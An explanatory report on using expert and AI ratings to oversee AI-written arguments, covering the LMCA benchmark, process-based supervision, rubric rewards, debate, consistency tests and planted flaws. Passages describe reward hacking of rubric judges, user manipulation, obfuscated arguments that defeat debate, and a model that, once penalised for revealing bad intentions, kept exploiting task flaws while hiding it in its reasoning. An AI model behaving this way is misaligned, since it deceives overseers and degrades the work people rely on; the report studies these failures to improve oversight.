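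Qwen's scores hardly changed when the critiques were reworded, and a version trained on the expert ratings kept its advantage on the reworded critiques. The expert ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect only the exact wording, but some signs of AI authorship, such as frequent generic points, would survive rewording. Having new experts rate the reworded critiques would be a more direct test.

A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will judge primarily AI-generated essays for the *AI Philosophy Competition*, with results due at the end of January 2027. The judges know that AI wrote most of every essay, so a general dislike of AI writing should affect all entries roughly equally. If the organisers published each judge's independent scores, the scores would provide some of the missing evidence on how far professional philosophers agree when rating long AI-written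 arguments.

### The 2026 release and its ceiling

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released in August 2026 in collaboration with Anthropic. It has 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. At least 782 of the arguments (54%) have only one rating, because there are only 679 more ratings than arguments. The validation set still has about 50 arguments.

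The headline score used to be based on the custom loss. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Most arguments were rated by only one expert, so their average is that expert's rating.

Cooper and colleagues use the agreement between experts to estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85, a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings. It couldn't reach 100 because those ratings contain random error. As with essay readers, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. Since some arguments have several ratings, the reliability of a single rater is probably a little lower, perhaps 0.65.

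This is much higher than the 0.44 for markers of French philosophy essays, the 0.37 for raters of intelligence reports or the 0.34 for journal reviewers. The LMCA raters had the advantage of developing the rubric themselves, discussing their large disagreements and usually judging a short text against a single position. The critiques also ranged from worthless to decisive, and in the 2025 version the average overall score was only a little above 0.3. Reliability would probably be lower for raters choosing between several strong arguments, because those arguments would differ less in quality.

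The ceiling also limits what a high score can show, because a model can score above 85 only by predicting the raters' quirks, such as Cooper's low opinion of the freedom critique. Even below 85, the experts could be wrong where they disagree with the model.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues also compared models by how well they ranked critiques of the same position. When a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between their human scores, so reversing critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02. GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later reported a loss of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8. The two models' losses are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of critiques and the later one averages three attempts per critique.

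The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of three tests. LMCA counts for 60%. The other two count for 20% each and are ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The highest realistic score is 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100), because the ceiling is 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (±2.1).

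Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Measuring further progress would then require more reliable ratings, most obviously through double-checking and additional raters.

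## Building oversight of AI reasoning on expert ratings

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA to measure how well AI systems judge arguments. People could use similar ratings to oversee the arguments that AI systems write, either by selecting the best ones or by rewarding a system during training for arguments that experts would rate highly. Both uses grew out of process-based oversight, which researchers first tested on problems with known answers.

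### From checked steps to scored answers

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares two ways to train an AI system that advises a business. Developers could reward advice that later proves profitable, or they could train the system on decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who examines them with AI tools. Ought preferred the second because waiting for results takes a long time, and it worried that a capable system might learn to make its measured results look good when they aren't. Since people can't easily judge a long task all at once, Ought proposed dividing it into short steps that make sense on their own. To help someone decide whether to take iron supplements, for example, a system would find studies, discard the unreliable ones and combine the rest.

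Ought also expected strong pressure in the other direction, toward training all the parts of a system together on one measure. This almost always improves that measure, but the parts then stop doing separate jobs that people can check.

According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky helped spread the idea of process-based supervision, which he got mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Since 2025 it has also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer considers each action's long-term merits, but the training doesn't reward the system for what happens later.

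*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on primary-school mathematics. One system learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another imitated people's step-by-step solutions. Two raters then looked for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers.

| | Trained on final answers | Trained on written steps |
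|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Mistake in the steps, average of two raters | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Mistake found by both raters | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Mistake found by at least one rater | 31.7% | 18.0% |

The two systems' final answers were about equally accurate, but the system trained on steps made fewer mistakes in its reasoning. The other system once calculated the right number of face masks in a solution that included the line "there are 2 days in a day".

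The last two rows show that raters often disagreed even about simple arithmetic. Assuming both raters reported mistakes equally often, kappa was only about 0.25 for the first system and 0.35 for the second. It was low partly because the researchers had removed the solutions with wrong answers, which left few mistakes to find. But each disagreement could be settled by working through the problem, and the researchers did this for the solutions they used to check their reward models.

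A reward model is an AI system that learns to predict ratings, so that developers can score far more text than people could read. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the solution the reward model chose was correct 78% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, this reward model chose a correct answer for 73% of questions, compared with 64% for one trained only on final answers.

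They also used the answer key to choose which solutions people would label. They looked for solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

### When nobody can check the steps

Without an answer key, researchers can't find convincing wrong solutions this way. They can look for arguments that an AI judge rates highly, but an expert then has to decide which of those are bad.

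Open-ended reasoning lacks a safeguard that mathematics provides. A false step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also teaches a system to take mostly right steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other fields a bad process can improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

A label for a philosophical step may also record only an opinion. Suppose one step in an argument is the claim that selecting an embryo wrongs nobody because it leaves nobody worse off. One specialist might mark that step as correct and another as the argument's main error, and no calculation would show who was right. A system trained on the first specialist's labels would learn that specialist's view.

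Rubrics allow training on such questions without labelling every step. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Another model scored answers against these criteria, and the scores served as rewards in training. On HealthBench, the best version of this method did up to 31% better than training on an AI judge's plain scores from 1 to 10. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

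However, the models that wrote the criteria could see a reference answer. In a smaller comparison, systems trained with such rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as with rubrics written by people (34.8%). When the models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, still above the 23.9% for systems trained on plain scores. Rubrics for conceptual questions would also have to be written without reference answers, since nobody has the right answer. LMCA avoids this problem by using the same seven dimensions for every critique, but this leaves much more to the rater's judgement.

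Interest in the method has grown quickly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys work that extends rubric rewards to tasks with no checkable answer, and work that uses them in mathematics to penalise bad steps that still lead to a right answer.

### Whether to rely on ratings

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate AI systems' work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He is fairly optimistic about work that experiments can test. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research (such as an overall strategy for AI safety), which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future have the same problem.

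Carlsmith's case for relying on human judgement assumes a modest goal, which is that the AI system only has to match the best human experts. People already identify the best experts' work by reading it. He argues that anyone who thinks humans could solve the alignment problem by themselves must also think they could recognise a solution. He adds that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even though they disagree about the big questions. The LMCA ratings support this, but the low agreement among the philosophers who judged counterexamples is a reason for caution.

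Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Disagreements in conceptual fields are common and long-lasting, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their own field is good. A developer who wants work at the level of the best experts must therefore decide whose opinion counts. Readers also usually have some evidence that a human colleague was trying to get things right. Carlsmith calls using this evidence "process-focused" evaluation, by which he means considering evidence about whoever produced the work, not supervising the steps. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so raters have to rely more on the text itself.

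Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a stronger case against this approach in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their argument applies even if the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone. If developers train a system on human approval, it will unlearn the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes may also look unlike human ones, which makes them harder to spot. In most fields, later experiments would expose such mistakes, as they eventually did when physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether". But if reviewers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, it may cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

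Even sound papers can mislead when someone combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each offer evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the system is unsafe, and each paper's findings are twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the ten findings are independent, the probability that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to a single finding, it falls only to 33%. Raters who judge the papers one at a time could correctly give all ten high scores without noticing the shared assumption.

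These objections are strongest against training a system on ratings. If a panel scores a sample of a system's essays and the developer never uses the scores in training, the system cannot learn from them what the panel overlooks. The panel's biases would still affect the scores, and a developer who kept releasing whichever system scored best would gradually select for those biases.

### What ratings cost and what selection gains

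Suppose an organisation wants reliable ratings of 1,000 AI-written arguments, and its experts are as consistent as the raters of intelligence reports, who had a single-rater reliability of 0.37. It would need seven raters per argument to reach a reliability of 0.80, as was the case for those reports. At ten minutes per rating, the middle of the range for short LMCA critiques, the 7,000 ratings would take about 1,170 hours. Split among seven experts, that is 167 hours each, or roughly a month of full-time work.

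The total depends heavily on the assumed reliability and the time needed to judge each argument. With a reliability of 0.65, the rough estimate for a single LMCA rating, three raters would be enough, and they would need 500 hours in total. If each argument took an hour to judge, as pieces of professional work did in GDPval, seven raters would need 7,000 hours.

An organisation might instead pay for one rating per text and use the scores to pick the best of 100. Assume that the texts' true quality and the raters' errors are both normally distributed and independent of each other. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so perfect scores would pick a text 2.5 standard deviations better than average. With imperfect scores, this figure shrinks in proportion to the correlation between score and true quality, which is the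 square root of the reliability:

Expected quality = √0.37 × 2.5 = 0.61 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

The chosen text would typically be about as good as the seventh best of the 100, but its score would greatly overstate its quality. If true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the chosen text would score about 91 on average, with an average true quality of about 65.

This calculation counts all the variance the raters share as quality. Suppose instead that a third of it comes from fluency rather than reasoning, as in the earlier essay example. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen text would be.

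| Raters per text | Quality, if raters share no errors | Quality, if they also reward fluency | Fluency, if they also reward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Adding raters still raises the winner's expected quality, though never above 2.0, and it also makes the winner more fluent. Someone who read only the winning texts would find them all unusually well written and might take this as further evidence that the selection was working.

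In this model, choosing from more texts always improves the expected quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Training can have worse effects, because it changes what the system writes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses an AI judge's score as:

Score = true quality + bias + random error

Random error mostly cancels out over many ratings, but a system can raise its scores by writing texts that exploit bias in the ratings. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward through flaws in how developers measure success. The quality of the texts may then stay the same or fall while the scores rise.

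### An AI judge trained on expert ratings

An AI judge could rate all 1,000 arguments for a tiny fraction of the cost of seven experts. In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether a few hundred expert ratings are enough to train such a judge, using LMCA ratings and Qwen 3.6-27B.

Their judge assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. In training, the researchers rewarded it for putting most of the probability near the expert's score. They split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways, and the judge improved on the test set every time. On average, training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

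The table shows results for one of the five splits, where the researchers also tried longer training. Ranking error is the loss for putting critiques of the same position in the wrong order.

| | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After 3 passes through the training data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

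The longer training halved the error with only 262 critiques. This suggests that Qwen already had much of the ability to judge arguments and needed fairly few examples to apply it.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or less. Before training, Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 written by AI and to 10% of the 42 written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. Some of the gap between AI and human critiques before training may come from how the LMCA researchers selected them.

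The trained judge kept its advantage on reworded critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised the wording. The Mandarin results were weaker at first, with the trained judge doing worse than the original on two of the five splits after three passes. The results in the table suggest that longer training might fix this.

The LMCA ratings come mainly from Emery Cooper, so neither test shows whether the judge learned to recognise good reasoning or to match Cooper's taste. Comparing the judge with a new panel of experts would help show which it learned.

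Cooper and colleagues describe a way to use expert ratings without any training. They show a model three arguments against a position, with the experts' ratings of each, and ask it to rate a fourth argument that another model has written. They report that this produces fairly accurate ratings. The method could help score new AI-written arguments, but only on positions for which experts have already rated several arguments.

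The researchers who trained Qwen hope that such judges can eventually serve as reward models. They haven't yet trained a system to write arguments that the judge rates highly, and they expect reward hacking to be "a major challenge".

Experiments in medicine suggest that this worry is justified. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini, a weak AI judge, and checked the results with three much stronger models. At the start, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria. But of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met, all three stronger judges rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that did only one of the two things a criterion required.

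With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the untrained model's answers when they didn't. The training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger effect in medical consultations. Coverage of the rubric rose by five percentage points, while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28, to less than half its original level.

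An AI judge's agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once another system has been trained to score well with it. Developers could have experts rate fresh samples throughout training, and stop training when the experts' scores no longer rise with the judge's. Checking with a second AI judge costs less than using experts, but that judge should come from a different model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the one used in training detected less of the damage.

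### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one wins. Pointing out the other's mistakes helps each system win, so the judge may only have to settle one disputed point instead of checking the whole argument. For example, if an opposing system showed that the sales and cost estimates in the furniture retailer's memo assumed different kinds of shop, the expert would only have to compare two passages.

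Debate works less well against an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose one system presents a 100-step argument with exactly one false step. The other system has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but doesn't know which step to attack. If it picks one at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. It could say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest system could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

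Breaking an argument into smaller parts doesn't solve this, because each part may look acceptable. If each of 100 independent steps is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is only 37%. Philosophical arguments are especially vulnerable, because the meaning of a word like "harm" can shift slightly over several pages without any single step looking wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, raise two further problems. Experts will disagree about some of the points that debaters dispute, such as how relevant an experiment is. Debate also usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions, which doesn't fit a case built from many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence.

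Carlsmith doubts that debate could make up for a judge's lack of knowledge. He suggests that even a large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research by listening to AI systems debate it. Experts might be in the same position if AI systems became much more capable than the experts themselves.

### Testing for contradictions

Some failures of reasoning can be detected without expert ratings. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% probability that machines can be conscious. In a separate conversation, it gives a 40% probability that machines can be conscious and deserve legal rights. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more likely. At least one answer must be wrong, whatever the truth about machine consciousness.

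ACCoRD, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this idea to beliefs and preferences. Language models generated nearly 14,000 sets of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, covering 18 types of logical constraint. The index uses only the 567 sets that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved by hand. As of August 2026, the best models still contradicted themselves often enough to score well below the maximum. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people should not trust its reasoning about those questions by default.

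A consistent model may still be wrong. A model that answered 50% to both questions about machine consciousness would pass that test without reasoning about either, and one with a coherent but mistaken moral theory could pass many more such tests. Consistency also may not rise steadily with ability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones on related tests, but warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse overall.

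Consistency tests are still a useful addition to ratings because the two fail in different ways. Raters may all be impressed by the same fluent essay, but their shared taste doesn't affect whether a system's probabilities contradict each other. A developer who trained a system on the tests would lose some of this benefit, since the system could learn to give consistent answers without reasoning any better.

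### Planting texts of known quality

English examination boards monitor their examiners with scripts that already have an agreed mark. Someone overseeing AI work could similarly mix arguments with known flaws into the work being rated, and count how many of those flaws the raters catch.

Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot the mistakes by themselves, and seeing whether debate or other AI assistance helps them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them with AI help. They also suggest testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer, and using the experts' verdicts in place of an answer key.

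The main advantage of planted flaws is that they test validity as well as reliability. If someone removes an essential premise from an argument and seven raters all praise it anyway, their agreement doesn't show that the argument is sound. Missing premises would be a good flaw to plant first, because readers of AI-written moral explanations noticed missing premises or steps much less often than contradictions.

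Adding 50 planted arguments to the batch of 1,000 would take seven raters about 58 more hours, which is fairly little extra work. But a small number of planted texts is weak evidence of how well a panel catches flaws. A panel that caught all 20 planted flaws could still be missing up to about one in seven flaws of the same kind (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. People can only plant mistakes they can think of, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, training will leave AI systems with mistakes that people don't think of. Researchers could narrow this gap by collecting arguments that raters praised but that later turned out to be flawed, then showing them to new raters. Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong solutions in a similar way, but this would be much slower because someone has to discover each flaw without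 an answer key.

Planting excellent arguments also matters, because a panel that gives everything a low score will catch every planted flaw. Only its scores for the excellent arguments will show that it can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

### The written argument and the computation behind it

All these methods judge what an AI system writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, because most of the computation takes place in the numerical activity of its neural network. A model could reach a conclusion first and then write a plausible argument for it, as people sometimes do.

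A model's judgement may depend little on the reasoning it writes. In the Qwen experiment, before any training, the model's ranking error was 0.108 when it rated critiques without writing anything and 0.100 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Most of its ability to judge the critiques evidently didn't come from the written reasoning, even though that reasoning would have appeared to explain its ratings.

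Whether experts need to know how an AI system reached its conclusions depends on what the rating is for. A philosopher who wants to know whether an objection to utilitarianism succeeds can judge the objection as written. But someone deciding whether to trust the system's next hundred strategic assessments needs to know what drives its conclusions. If the system recommends whatever its users already seem to favour and then finds good arguments for it, experts could rate each argument highly and still not notice the pattern. They would be more likely to notice it if they posed the same question as users with opposite views and compared the system's conclusions.

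Rewarding a system for how its reasoning reads could also make the reasoning less informative. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks but stopped writing about it.
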